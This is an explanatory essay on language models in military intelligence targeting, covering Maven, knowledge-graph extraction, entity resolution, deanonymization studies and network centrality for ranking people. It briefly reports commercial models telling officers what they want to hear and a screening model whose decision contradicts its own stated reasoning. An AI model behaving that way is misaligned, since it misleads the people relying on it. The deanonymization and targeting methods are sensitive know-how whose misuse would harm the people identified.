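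Palantir's chief technology officer, Sankar, gave the sceptics some support in 2024 when he told investors that AI models were becoming more alike and much cheaper to run, and that "the value is in the application and workflow layer", which is what Palantir sells. The Pentagon has since replaced Claude in Maven and kept the system, so no single company's model seems indispensable. But the replacements are also language models, so the change doesn't show that Maven would work as well without one.

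Some sceptics go further and argue that general-purpose models are the wrong tool for war. Andrew Markoff, a former Marine special operations officer who co-founded the company Smack Technologies, makes this argument in Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026). He says that "there is no training set for World War Three" and that models like Claude can't balance competing goals or calculate which munitions have to be where, and when. His claim is about coordinating an attack, so someone could accept it and still think Claude the best available tool for finding a name in 10,000 interrogation reports. Even for planning, the claim may be weaker than it seems, because a model that is bad at a calculation can write a program to do it. The user in China whose case Anthropic described had Claude write software that ranked radars and assigned jamming aircraft to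 them.

Markoff sells a rival product. His company, Smack, had just announced $32 million from investors, and he had worked at Palantir after leaving the Marines. In Cerebral Valley's *Smack is Building the First Defense AI Lab for Decision Dominance*, he says Smack is working to help users "decide what to target" and identify the right nodes in a network. So he doesn't object to software that helps choose targets, provided it comes from specialists.

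For work on intelligence files, the more serious problem is uncertainty. Commanders want to know how sure an analyst is, and a good statistical model gives a range of plausible values with its estimate. A language model can write up a guess from one doubtful report as fluently as a conclusion from twenty good ones. Users can ask how confident it is, but somebody then has to check those answers against cases with known outcomes. Pete Walker, a retired Navy commander at the defence company IntelliGenesis, adds that the big commercial models often give users the answers they want. An officer who asks whether Abu Omar is the cell's financier may be more likely to hear that he is. Walker's company is developing a method to make models challenge such assumptions, so he too has an interest in the problem.

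The Pentagon and Anthropic had doubts as well. According to Defense One, the Pentagon worried that the models would hallucinate or fail to follow instructions, but deployed Anthropic's widely because it was anxious to get some generative AI to its staff. An Anthropic official said the company didn't think it was safe for the military to rely on its models in combat. Companies don't often warn customers against relying on their products, but Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over what limits it could set.

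The sceptics seem to be right about most of Maven's history, but calling a language model an "interface" may understate what it can do with files. Older software could easily search an interrogation report for a word, but somebody usually had to read the report to enter the people it mentioned, and the ties between them, into a database.

### Volume, speed and deference

The critics care less about which program did what. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey argue that the "red lines" AI companies draw around weapons with no human involvement set a very low bar, because they leave out the decision-support systems that armed forces already use. As these systems produce more candidates more quickly, reviewers have less time for each one, and they tend to defer to the output because it looks authoritative. Human approval can then become a formality. Some Israeli soldiers reportedly had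 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000 in Gaza. At that rate, one person could approve the whole list in about 206 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work.

A more accurate model can lead to more wrong targets if the staff uses the time it saves to attack more. Suppose a staff approves 50 targets a week and one of them is wrong, an error rate of 2 percent. New software cuts the rate to 0.5 percent but also lets the staff approve 1,000 targets a week, so five are now wrong instead of one. If the staff still approved only 50, the software would reduce the number of mistakes.

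Stanley hopes people and machines will use the time to check each other. But the Pentagon cut its centre for protecting civilians from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025. The department says the centre developed both a layer of civilian information for Maven and an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time needed to validate such information by 97 percent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey object that nobody has independently verified this and that faster validation isn't necessarily better. Palantir has noticed the concern, and by November its sales pitch focused on civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

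Airwars uses a fictional attack to show how an analyst might defer to a score. Christo, the man with a score of seven, has made six calls to members of the opposing army in two weeks. About 20 percent of his Instagram followers and 30 percent of his Facebook connections are in that army, and cameras have recorded him near one of its bases three times. All of that could be true of a shopkeeper in a garrison town. The analyst has three minutes to decide, can't read the local dialect and has no translator available, so the analyst skips the rest of the evidence and confirms the score. Because the story is fiction by campaigners, it can't show how often this happens.

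The critics' factual evidence is weaker than their argument. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where it arrived in December 2017, but Maven was used there for image recognition, and the number of strikes that used it is still secret. Shoker and Dorsey state as fact that language models identified targets in Iran, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether they did. That doesn't weaken their case much, since reviewers can be short of time whichever program proposes the targets. Shoker used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team. Dorsey teaches international law and is managing editor of Opinio Juris, the site that published the article.

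Nearly everyone uses the school in Minab as evidence for their view. Defense One infers that Maven let targeting run faster than people could validate it. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, blames old data and a lack of human diligence, which was probably made worse by cuts to civilian-protection staff. The mistake in the database was at least ten years old, so a slower staff might have missed it too. But Stanley's human-machine team should be good at comparing old entries with recent images, and apparently neither the people nor the machines did this in time.

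### Where the views meet and part

Most of these people agree that a language model is one part of a larger system, that the system has made targeting faster, and that a person should approve each target. RUSI thinks that the public misunderstands AI's role in the Iran strikes and still regards the pace as the deeper risk. It would be quite consistent to believe that language models save analysts a lot of time, add little to the identification of targets and make careless approval more likely. The remaining disagreement comes down to a few questions, most of them open to evidence:

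- Can a model turn thousands of reports into correct entries about people and ties? If it can, it is more than an interface. If it keeps merging men with the same name, analysts will spend the time they saved looking for its mistakes.
- Does a person's place among those ties reveal rank or influence? None of the productivity figures bears on this.
- What happens to a ranking when records are missing? Cukor's argument works best if the answer is already somewhere in the data. Faster reading won't find a leader who left no trace there.
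- How many of the people whom a system flags are false positives? The harm depends on this number and on how many people the system examines.
- Do human reviewers catch the errors in the time they actually get? Stanley's case depends on it, and Shoker and Dorsey expect deference instead.
- What does the law require an armed force to check before an attack? Shoker and Dorsey argue that better technology can raise the standard, because it makes more precautions feasible. On that view, a force that can check a database against last month's images has less excuse for not doing so.

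## Can a model turn files into a reliable record of people and ties?

Software turns reports into a network in four steps. It finds the names in the text, matches those that refer to the same person (entity resolution), and identifies the relationships the text describes between people. It then merges the results from every document into a knowledge graph, a database of people, places and things with named relations between them. A language model can do all four steps, or an agency can use one for a single step and older programs for the rest.

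Small error rates add up over these steps. To record that one man paid another, the software has to make five correct judgements, because it must find two names, match each to the right person and identify the payment correctly. If each judgement is right 95 percent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the whole entry is right only about 77 percent of the time. At 99 percent per judgement, that rises to about 95 percent.

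### Finding the names

If the software misses a name, that person and their ties are missing from the network. Names are hard to detect in private messages because people abbreviate them and leave out capital letters. *Combining Knowledge Graphs and NLP to Analyze Instant Messaging Data in Criminal Investigations* (Pozzi, Barbera and colleagues, 2025) uses phone data from a fraud case and a corruption case in Italy. The corruption case alone had 364,690 messages in 1,442 chats. Investigators told the researchers that in most cases a complete analysis of even one phone was almost impossible.

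The researchers' program looked for people, organisations, places, dates and sums of money. They tested it on six chats that they had annotated themselves. Only 44.0 percent of the items it marked matched an annotation exactly, and it found 21.4 percent of the annotated items. Counting partial matches, such as half of a full name, it found 35.1 percent.

The program used an older and much smaller kind of language model, so an agency with a current one should do far better. But the test may have overstated the program's performance, because the researchers made their annotations by correcting its output, and people who correct a draft can overlook what it left out.

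The phones recorded who had sent each message, so the program could identify the participants without reading the messages. It had to read them to find the people they mentioned, and such mentions may be the only trace of a leader who avoids telephones.

Recordings add another source of error, because software has to turn speech into text before anyone can search it. Pozzi and colleagues chose a speech recogniser after testing several on clean Italian recordings to which they had added noise. The best one made about 28 errors per 100 words. Investigators were surprised by how good its transcripts were, and the mistakes didn't worry them because they always check the original audio. The researchers estimate that transcribing an hour of speech by hand can take up to eight hours, so even a flawed transcript saves time if it helps an investigator choose which recording to play. A flawed transcript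 is much more dangerous if another program extracts names from it and nobody checks the audio. Dialect makes the problem worse, which is one reason to train a model on real calls, as Unit 8200 did.

### One person or two

A database that lists one person as two can hide a link. Suppose one report says that Khalid met Abu Omar, and another says that a man called Yusuf bought explosives. If Yusuf is Abu Omar's real name, Khalid has met a man who bought explosives, but a database with separate entries for Yusuf and Abu Omar won't show it.

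Merging two people into one record creates false ties. Suppose a landlord called Abu Omar has 30 contacts and a financier called Abu Omar has 20 others. If the software treats them as one man, it links 600 pairs of people through a shared contact who doesn't exist. For example, the landlord's plumber would appear as a contact of a contact of everyone the financier has paid.

Names alone can't show which mistake the software is making. *Linking Hadith Narrator Identities Across Heterogeneous Arabic Biographical Databases* (2026) uses a database of Muslim scholars in which common names such as Muhammad appear in about 920 records. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), which deals with historical figures from the Mongol world, points out that transliteration (rewriting a name in another script) can show that two spellings are plausibly the same name, but not that two records with that name describe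 the same person. To establish that, an analyst needs other information, such as a date of birth, a home town or a telephone number.

Banks also have to match records when they check customers against sanctions lists, and they can test their software on public data. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) has 756,000 pairs of entries that analysts have labelled as matching or not. A program with fixed rules scored 91.3 percent, and language models scored 98 to 99 percent. The program tended to merge entries that didn't match, while the models' mistakes came mainly from names in different scripts.

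That result is impressive, but it starts from pairs that somebody has already matched up. In a large archive, a search program first has to find the possible matches. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tested both stages on 12,200 invented customers of a Turkish bank, 1,200 of whom represented people on the British and EU sanctions lists. Some of these 1,200 had a Turkish spelling of an Arabic name, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman, and a search that compared spellings found only 69 percent of them. Adding a second search, of the kind used in retrieval systems, raised this to 74 percent.

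Three recent open-weight models then judged the alerts from the spelling search and missed only 1.5 to 2.2 percent of the listed people the search had found. The best model wrongly flagged 7 of the 1,653 innocent customers with an alert, while a simple rule based on dates of birth flagged 298. The search missed far more of the listed people with Turkish spellings than the models did, so an agency that buys a better model but keeps its old search will still miss them.

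Huyut also found that the models were less safe than they first appeared. A test fixed in advance checked whether they missed more listed people than the rule did, and they passed only because 21 of the invented customers had the wrong dates of birth. Without those customers, the rule missed nobody and none of the models passed. One model treated small differences in a date as proof that two people were different, and another did the same with typing errors and changes in word order. The third cleared some people even though its own explanation supported passing them on, so anyone who checks a model's work by reading its reasons should also check that its decision follows from them.

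All these customers' records included a date of birth, and the models had a written policy on how to use it. An intercepted call may contain only a nickname, just as some of the Islamic State's forms gave only a kunya.

### Names in another script

The models' trouble with scripts can lead to either mistake. For *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) collected 601 pairs of names that belonged to one person, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, and matched each with a pair that belonged to two people. They asked small language models whether the names in each pair referred to the same person.

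When asked in Marathi, the model Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1 percent of the true pairs with names in the Latin alphabet and 8.5 percent with names in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. It rejected nearly all the false pairs in both scripts, so a database built with it would split many people across separate records but rarely merge different people into one. Gemma-2-2b would merge many different people, because in Devanagari it accepted about three-quarters of the false pairs along with 91.8 percent of the true ones.

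Both models are small and old, and the best current ones should do much better. Qwen's internal scores were usually higher for true pairs than for false ones, but it failed because it required much too high a score to answer yes. When Gopal and colleagues added a single constant to its scores, its average accuracy over true and false pairs rose from 52.5 percent, barely better than chance, to 87.9 percent. An agency could make the same correction only if it had a set of names in the right script for which it already knew the answers. The correction for one script may also be wrong for another.

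### Anthropic's account-linking evaluation

The public test closest to intelligence work is in Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026). The company generated social media posts and messages for two fictional protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata, imitating material from WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook. In each of 200 tasks, a model had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person. It also had to sort people into those of interest to an intelligence service, their close associates and people who were irrelevant.

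There were 68 easy tasks, 68 medium ones and 64 hard ones. Difficulty depended on factors such as the number of accounts and how much evidence linked them. Anthropic scored the models with F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the true answers and gives few false ones. Anthropic's own Mythos Preview was best at linking accounts at every level of difficulty, and came closest to the highest score that the evidence allowed. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, did about as well as the leading models on easy and medium tasks but fell behind on the hard ones, which had more irrelevant material and people who hid their identities more carefully.

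The models differed less at sorting people into categories. Mythos Preview was again the best, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 was the worst, and Kimi K3 was in the middle with two of Anthropic's stronger models, Mythos 5 and Opus 5. A service that Anthropic bans could therefore get most of this ability elsewhere.

The median task contained about 37,000 words. Anthropic estimates that a human analyst would need about 2.5 hours to read that much, and far longer to analyse it systematically. Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes on average, about 14 times as fast as a person could read the text, but this doesn't include the time a person would need to check the result.

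These results are better evidence of which model is best than of how often any of them would be right in a real investigation. Anthropic presents them this way because the posts were repetitive and sounded unnatural. A language model wrote the posts and may have left clues that other language models detect unusually easily. No human analysts did the same tasks, so the comparison with people covers speed but not accuracy. Anthropic also had an interest in the results, because it used them to argue for its own safeguards and for protecting democracies' lead in computer chips.

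Some of the company's other tests used real data and exposed mistakes that could also occur in a file on a person. In one, the models had to say where a photograph was taken. One photograph showed the Stag's Head, a pub in Cape Town, but Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 got stuck on a more famous pub of that name in New Zealand. A model could confuse an obscure man with a well-known namesake in the same way.

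In another test, the models had to estimate where Twitter users lived from a week of their posts. At least one model placed 135 users within a kilometre of home, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the model had evidence for it. Anthropic judged that 23 of the 135 were mostly lucky guesses, where the model had worked out the right metropolitan area and picked its centre, and the user happened to live nearby.

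### Linking real accounts

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) gives error rates for real people. The researchers took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their profiles to LinkedIn, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. A language model with web access tried to identify them. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. About one in ten of the names it gave was wrong.

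In a second set of tests, the system matched profiles from a fixed collection, and the researchers could make it stricter about which matches it accepted. When they required 99 percent of its matches to be right, it still linked 45.1 percent of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles, compared with 0.1 percent for the best older method. But at the same standard, it found only 2.8 percent of the matches when linking the accounts of people who discussed films in different parts of Reddit.

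The two tasks used the same general approach, so most of the difference must come from what people had written. A career history identifies someone much better than opinions about films do. If a model links 45 percent of the accounts in one archive, an agency can't assume it will link a similar share in the next.

Even these figures probably understate how hard it is to identify people in intelligence files. Lermen and colleagues warn that people who link their own profiles may never have cared about anonymity, so other users should be harder to identify. In most of their matching tests, every person also had a true match in the collection. A man on an intercepted call may not be in the agency's files, in which case any name the software gives him will be wrong.

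### Networks from court records

Linking accounts doesn't show how the people are connected. Researchers at George Mason University have worked on that problem using American court opinions about human smuggling. *CORE-KG* (Meher, Domeniconi and Correa-Cabrera, 2025) describes their first program, *LINK-KG* (Meher, Domeniconi and Correa-Cabrera, 2025) describes its successor, and *FineREX* (Feldman, Meher and Domeniconi, 2026) describes a later, faster version. All three programs use open-weight models from Meta's Llama family, which are now well behind the best models.

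The researchers counted two kinds of fault. A duplicate is an extra entry for a person, place or thing that already has one. Noise is an entry, such as "court" or "appeal", that appears in the document but has nothing to do with the smugglers.

| Program | Test documents | Duplicates | Noise | Did anyone check the ties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-KG | 20 cases | 30.4% → 20.3% | 27.4% → about 16.9% | No |
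| LINK-KG | 9 long cases | 36.0% → 17.8% | 40.7% → 17.6% | No |
| FineREX | The same 9 long cases | 17.8% → 11.2% | 17.6% → 9.0% | Only in a separate set of short passages |

The first two rows compare each program with GraphRAG, a general tool for building knowledge graphs, and the last row compares FineREX with LINK-KG. The headline figures for LINK-KG, 45.21 percent fewer duplicates and 32.22 percent less noise, average its gains over both GraphRAG and CORE-KG on short and long cases. FineREX did not improve every result, as duplicates rose from 10.6 to 13.9 percent in seven shorter cases.

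Removing duplicates can give a fuller record of a person's ties. In one case, GraphRAG split the main defendant into "Y." and "A.Y.", so neither entry had all of the defendant's ties. CORE-KG merged the two entries. But court opinions also use one description for several people. "The driver" may be a smuggler in one sentence and a border patrol agent in another, and "the agent" may be a different officer at each checkpoint. Meher and colleagues designed LINK-KG to use the surrounding text to tell such people apart, since a wrong merger would create a false tie between an officer and the smugglers. The program is supposed to leave a phrase unresolved when it doesn't name anyone, such as "the male passengers".

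These measures don't show whether the ties are true. A program that merged everyone into one person would have no duplicates, and one that discarded half the people might have less noise. For the seven shorter cases, GraphRAG averaged about 70 entries per case and LINK-KG about 35. Many of the missing entries were duplicates or noise, but some could have been real people. Meher and colleagues raise this possibility about a case in which CORE-KG had slightly fewer duplicates than LINK-KG. CORE-KG found fewer entries in total, so it had less to duplicate, but it may also have missed something.

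Both earlier studies report that no annotated correct network existed for these cases. An expert reviewed the duplicates and the noise, but nobody compared the ties in the graphs with a list of the ties stated in the documents. The studies therefore provide good evidence that the graphs became tidier, but hardly any that an investigator could rely on a tie shown between two people.

FineREX is more informative because it compares the models' output with human annotations. Two students marked every relevant person, place and thing in 512 passages of one to three sentences, and the 2,591 relations between them. The researchers trained a small Llama model on most of the passages and tested it on the rest, repeating this 30 times with different splits. The trained model found 56.7 percent of the relations the students had marked, and 53.4 percent of the relations it reported were right. A much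 larger Llama model without this training was right about as often when it reported a relation, but found only 15.1 percent of those the students had marked.

In a file with 100 real relations, the trained model would find about 57, miss 43 and add about 49 that don't match anything the students marked. Some of those 49 would be trivial errors, such as misspellings, that an analyst might forgive but the researchers counted as wrong. The researchers also required the correct direction, so "A hired B" was wrong if the students had written that B hired A. An error like that is more serious because it can mislead an analyst about who was in charge.

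The test was easier than working with real files. A judge had already put the facts in order, the text was in English, and no passage was longer than three sentences, so the model never had to connect a name on page 2 with an event on page 40. The students' annotations also record only what the opinion says, so if a witness lied about what the smugglers did and the court believed it, a perfect program would have extracted the lie. Current models would probably find many more of the relations, but measuring how many would require the same kind of test.

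FineREX took about 43 minutes per case, half as long as LINK-KG took. At the reading speed Anthropic assumed, a person could read about 10,000 words in that time, so building a graph isn't necessarily faster than reading the document.

### How a rumour becomes a fact

A model can link the right two people but lose the details an analyst needs to judge how much the tie matters. In *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?*, Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty (2026) tested GPT-4, now a very old model, on ten documents about a fictional terrorist plot. The answer key stated that one character had deposited cheques drawn on another's account, and it identified the account and the bank. One of the analyses reduced this to "financial ties". That phrase is accurate, but it omits who paid whom and could equally describe two people who share a mortgage.

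In an earlier study, crowd workers analysed the same plot and covered 17 of the key facts, all in full. GPT-4 covered six when the researchers asked it directly for theories of the plot, and nine when they took it through the analysis step by step. It did better on the theories when asked directly, covering 10 of the 15 in the answer key against the crowd's four, but it covered only three in the step-by-step version. Li and colleagues scored matches with the key and did not count wrong theories, so a model could score well by proposing many. The numbers matter little now because they come from one small exercise with an old model. But the pattern of plausible theories with few supporting details is still a bad one for an intelligence file, because an analyst would check the details.

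Doubt can be lost in the same way. If a prisoner says he heard from a cousin that Abu Omar had paid for the house, a program may record only that Abu Omar paid for it. The agency may have graded the report as coming from an unreliable source, but unless the program copies that grade to the new entry, a reader can't tell from the entry how reliable the source was.

FineREX partly records uncertainty by giving each relation a strength from 0 to 10, with vague or uncertain statements scoring 3 or less. When several passages mention the same two people, the program averages the scores and rounds down. A rumour with a score of 2 and a plain statement with a score of 8 therefore produce a relation of strength 5, which the researchers define as one the text states explicitly but with little detail, and that describes neither passage. The two passages may also concern different kinds of relation,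 because Feldman and colleagues merge all the relations between two people into one link. They acknowledge that keeping the kinds separate could support a richer analysis but would take more computing.

The score also measures how firmly somebody said something, not whether it is true. The program would give a high score to an informer with a grudge who states flatly that Khalid runs the cell, and a low score to an honest witness who says "I think Khalid was only a guest." This lets people plant falsehoods by sounding certain.

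Repetition makes this harder to detect. If the informer tells the same story to two cousins and all three talk to the agency, the agency has three reports but only one source. FineREX removes identical sentences when it merges documents, but three retellings in different words would all remain. Its averaging would not make the tie any stronger, but a program that counted reports would treat the story as well confirmed.

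Contradictions need similar care. One report might describe Khalid as taking orders from Abu Omar, and another might describe the reverse. One source may be wrong, or the men may have switched roles between the reports. An analyst can try to find out if the graph keeps both statements with their dates and sources, but a single line between the men would hide the disagreement.

The best protection is to link every entry to the passage it came from and to the source's grade. Pozzi and colleagues built their prototype this way, so that investigators could open the original message and correct the program's annotations. With these links, someone can find out that the tie between Abu Omar and the house rests on a cousin's story, although the links don't make the extraction more accurate.

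### More than an interface

On real accounts, language models made links that the older method almost never made at the same level of accuracy, and on sanctions lists they beat fixed rules. This favours the first view, that the models can get more out of files an agency already has, and sceptics are wrong if they think a model is only an interface.

The evidence supports using language models to produce leads, not a finished record. If an analyst checks a proposed tie in two documents and finds it is wrong, they lose a few minutes. If a second program treats the same tie as fact and uses it to rank people, the mistake can affect everyone connected to the two people it links. Critics have the better argument about this second use, because a false tie looks the same as a true one on the chart and each new batch of files adds more of both.

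Checking the model's output uses up some of the time it saved. If the model proposes 1,000 ties and an analyst needs two minutes to compare each with its source, the check takes about 33 hours, which is still much less than reading a large archive in full. The check would catch many of the false ties, but it wouldn't find any that the model had missed.

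## Does a place in the network show rank and influence?

An agency with a correct record of who is in touch with whom still has to work out who matters, whether because of formal rank, influence over others or importance to the group's functioning. One person can have all three, but a retired founder may settle every quarrel without holding any rank, and a forger may influence nobody even though the group can't cross a border without the forger's false papers.

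Analysts use a list of ties between people to calculate centrality, a number that scores each person's position in the network. They often read a high score as a sign of importance, although the list doesn't record rank or influence.

### Contacts and shortest paths

The simplest centrality score is degree, the number of people with whom someone has a tie:

degree(i) = Σ a(i, j)

Here a(i, j) is 1 if i and j have a tie and 0 if they don't, and the sum runs over everyone else in the network. Betweenness counts how often a person lies on the shortest paths between others:

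betweenness(i) = Σ σ(s, t | i) / σ(s, t)

This sum counts every pair of other people, s and t, once. The denominator, σ(s, t), is the number of shortest paths between them, and the numerator is the number of those paths that pass through i. If a pair has two shortest paths and i is on one of them, the pair adds a half to i's score.

*Using social network analysis to combat organized crime* illustrates centrality with a star, an example from the sociologist Linton Freeman. One person has ties to everyone else, and the others have no ties to one another. The person in the middle has the most ties (the highest degree), and all the shortest paths between the others run through that person. This position doesn't show whether the person is the boss or the receptionist.

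An invented group of seven shows how far position and rank can come apart. Its ties are A–B, B–C, C–D, C–E, C–F and F–G.

| Person | Role | Degree | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Leader | 1 | 0 |
| B | Deputy | 2 | 5 |
| C | Dispatcher | 4 | 13 |
| D | Lookout | 1 | 0 |
| E | Lookout | 1 | 0 |
| F | Driver | 2 | 5 |
| G | Mechanic | 1 | 0 |

C's score can be checked by removing C from the network. The other six people form 15 pairs, and only two of those pairs, A with B and F with G, can still reach each other, so C was on the path between the other 13. B lies between A and each of the five remaining people, and F does the same for G. Nobody needs to go through A, the leader, to reach anyone else, so A scores zero.

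A more complex formula wouldn't help. If A swaps places with G, and B with F, the list of ties stays the same. Any score that depends only on the ties must therefore give the leader and the mechanic the same value, and likewise the deputy and the driver. To tell them apart, an analyst needs another kind of information.

Call records show who called whom and when, as well as who has ties to whom. *The Use of Structures in Communication Networks to Track Membership* develops three techniques for analysing such records automatically to detect terrorist networks and, if possible, their command structure. In the invented group, calls might often go from A to B, then from B to C, and then from C to everyone else, all within an hour. That would suggest that orders start with A. But when the car breaks down, the calls start with G and travel the other way, and the records alone don't show which calls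 pass on orders and which report a problem with the car.

### Leaders and brokers in real groups

The best-known success for centrality is a map of the people behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. Valdis Krebs, a consultant who normally mapped companies, built it from newspaper reports in the following weeks and included the 19 hijackers and about 40 associates. Krebs reports in *Uncloaking Terrorist Networks* that Mohamed Atta ranked first on degree, betweenness and closeness, a score based on how few steps a person needs to reach everyone else. Atta had ties to 36 percent of the others and scored 0.588 for betweenness, on a scale where 1 would mean lying on every shortest path. The next person scored 0.252. Atta did lead the hijackers, so all three measures ranked the actual leader first.

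But by then Atta was widely known to be the ringleader, so investigators and reporters probably looked harder for his contacts, and each one they found raised his score. In another version of the article, *Mapping Networks of Terrorist Cells*, Krebs (2002) concedes that analysing a network after an event is fairly easy and that mapping one beforehand is much harder.

The rest of the ranking is less impressive. Essid Sami Ben Khemais and Zacarias Moussaoui ranked second and third on betweenness, but neither was on the planes. Marwan al-Shehhi, who flew the second plane into the World Trade Center, ranked second on degree but seventh on betweenness. Ziad Jarrah, another of the four pilots, ranked 17th on betweenness. Osama bin Laden and Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks, don't appear in the ranking. The map correctly identified the leader of the team in the United States, but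 nobody could have used it to find the men who sent the team.

The hijackers also limited their contact with one another. When Krebs mapped only the ties that the 19 had formed by living or training together, the average distance between two of them was 4.75 steps, and some men on the same flight were more than two steps apart. Adding six temporary ties from meetings, including one in Las Vegas, cut the average to 2.79. The men's positions in the network therefore depended partly on whether the map included a few brief meetings.

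Criminologists have tested centrality on more groups, because trials produce records of who was in touch with whom. They often use betweenness to find brokers, who connect people not otherwise in contact. Morselli (2010), in *Assessing Vulnerable and Strategic Positions in a Criminal Network*, studied a drug distribution network around the Hells Angels in Quebec while the police were investigating it. People with a high degree were more likely to be arrested, while those with high betweenness were less likely. The strongest brokers were less likely to be members of the Hells Angels, so an investigator who used betweenness to judge rank in the gang would have been led towards people outside it.

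Morselli's result is good evidence that brokerage and membership do not always go together. The link between degree and arrest is harder to interpret. Having many contacts may expose a person to the police, but the police may also record more contacts for people they already plan to arrest.

According to Cavallaro, De Meo and colleagues (2020), in *Disrupting Resilient Criminal Networks Through Data Analysis*, the criminologist Francesco Calderoni found a similar pattern in cocaine trafficking by the 'Ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria. High-status members managed the trade indirectly and kept middle-level criminals in the more central and visible positions. The invented group has the same arrangement, with C in the middle and A out of sight. Catlin, Berlusconi and Lloyd (2025), in *The Game is the Game*, similarly conclude from the wider literature that the key players in criminal networks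 are often people of medium status who organise the daily work, and seldom bosses. They also mention a human trafficking network in which the "madams" were prominent but had few direct ties.

Network measures sometimes can't distinguish a busy contact from a discreet broker. In both of the 'Ndrangheta networks in *Strategic Positioning in Mafia Networks*, degree (how many contacts a person has) and betweenness (how often a person lies on the shortest path between others) were highly correlated, so the people with the most contacts were mostly also the ones linking others. When an analyst calculates several scores that are correlated like this, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

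The source of the ties can affect a person's score as much as the formula does. Cavallaro and colleagues built two networks from one Sicilian investigation, which ran from 2003 to 2007 and concerned two Mafia clans that had infiltrated public construction contracts. The network based on police surveillance of meetings had 101 people and 256 ties, and the one based on tapped telephones had 100 people and 124 ties. Only 47 people were in both, so more than half the people in each network would have had no score in the other, including anyone who attended meetings but left telephone calls to subordinates.

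Meeting records may be more useful than phone records for finding leaders, because a boss can avoid the telephone more easily than he can avoid every gathering. *Betweenness to assess leaders in criminal networks*, by Grassi, Calderoni and Bianchi, compares several versions of betweenness for identifying criminal leaders from meeting attendance. But an attendance list doesn't show who spoke to whom. If software links everyone who was present, a meeting of ten people produces 45 ties and a wedding with 100 guests produces 4,950. A relative who goes to every wedding could then rank above a man who attends only the meetings where the leaders make decisions.

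People's positions also change. Catlin and colleagues followed a group that smuggled cocaine and hashish into Italy through a two-year investigation, during which the police arrested one of its key members. They used Katz centrality, which counts indirect contacts as well as direct ones, giving less weight to longer chains. They calculated it over time, which let them distinguish people who stayed central throughout from people who made an important contribution for a limited period. A single score for the whole two years can hide that difference, and may make a man who left the group long ago look like a current organiser.

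The studies suggest that centrality is better at finding coordinators than commanders. That may be what an armed force wants, since analysts following American targeting doctrine look at what a person does for the adversary. But a high centrality score is weak evidence that someone gives the orders, and ties alone are weak evidence of influence. C's ties show an opportunity to affect many people, but an analyst would have to check whether those people behaved differently as a result.

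### What happens when the top-ranked person is removed

If a centrality score identifies the people a group depends on, removing them should do more damage than removing others. Researchers usually test this on a computer by deleting people from a recorded network and measuring the largest group still connected. In the seven-person example, deleting C, the dispatcher, cuts the largest connected group from seven people to two, a fall of 71 percent. Deleting A, the leader, leaves the other six connected, a fall of 14 percent, so by this measure losing the dispatcher does five times as much damage.

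Cavallaro and colleagues ran this test on their Sicilian networks. They deleted people one at a time, to imitate separate arrests, or five at a time, to imitate a police raid. They chose whom to delete by degree, betweenness, Katz centrality or collective influence, a score that reflects how many contacts a person's neighbours have. They report that betweenness worked best, and that deleting about 5 percent of members (roughly five people) cut connectivity by 70 percent.

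The 70 percent figure measures how many people could still reach one another, not how much crime the clans could still commit. The test also favours betweenness, which is designed to find people whose removal interrupts paths. Its lead over the other scores may be small, because Cavallaro and colleagues write elsewhere in the article that every measure except Katz performed similarly on the networks that took account of how often people were in contact. *Using social network analysis to combat organized crime* reports different results, so the figure isn't settled even for Mafia cases.

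The bigger weakness is that nobody in the simulation reacts to arrests. In the invented group, B could repair all the damage from C's arrest by calling D, E and F. Cavallaro and colleagues say they had no information on how the clans re-established contact after arrests. A real group has less time to recover from a raid than from separate arrests, so the lack of reaction probably explains why raids did no more damage in their simulation. They also note that criminals often find replacements among relatives and friends, who are already close by in the network.

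Other simulations give betweenness some support. Masson and Wilkins (2013), in *The Small World of 9/11 and the Implications for Network Dismantlement Strategies*, reconstructed the network behind the attacks at four stages between 1998 and August 2001. Betweenness performed better than the other traditional measures at every stage, though their own new measure did better still. They concluded that the network would have been easy to detect but hard to dismantle, because it contained large clusters of closely connected people. Removing one person from such a cluster leaves the others in touch.

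Skills are another reason to doubt a ranking based only on ties. If D were the group's only forger, losing D might stop its work for months, yet D's betweenness is zero. To account for skills, *Human and social capital strategies for Mafia network disruption* (2022) simulates removing people by role as well as by centrality. The roles include soldiers, entrepreneurs and caporegimes (middle managers who direct groups of soldiers). Krebs similarly points out that the four pilots had both rare skills and many ties, which would have made the plot easier to disrupt if anyone had discovered it in time.

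Studies disagree about what happens when states kill or capture real leaders. Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) found that removing leaders generally did little to make terrorist groups collapse, especially if the groups were large, old or religious. Patrick Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) found that governments that succeeded in removing an insurgency's leader were more likely to defeat it, and that violence tended to fall afterwards.

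The disagreement is partly about which cases to compare. Governments may find it easier to reach the leaders of groups that are already losing, which would make the killings look more effective than they are. Johnston therefore compared successful attempts with failed ones, arguing that luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. This is better than comparing groups that lost a leader with groups nobody attacked, but strong groups may also protect their leaders better, so luck is unlikely to explain every failure. Jordan and Johnston also ask somewhat different questions, because an insurgency can lose a war without dissolving, and a group can survive while carrying out fewer attacks.

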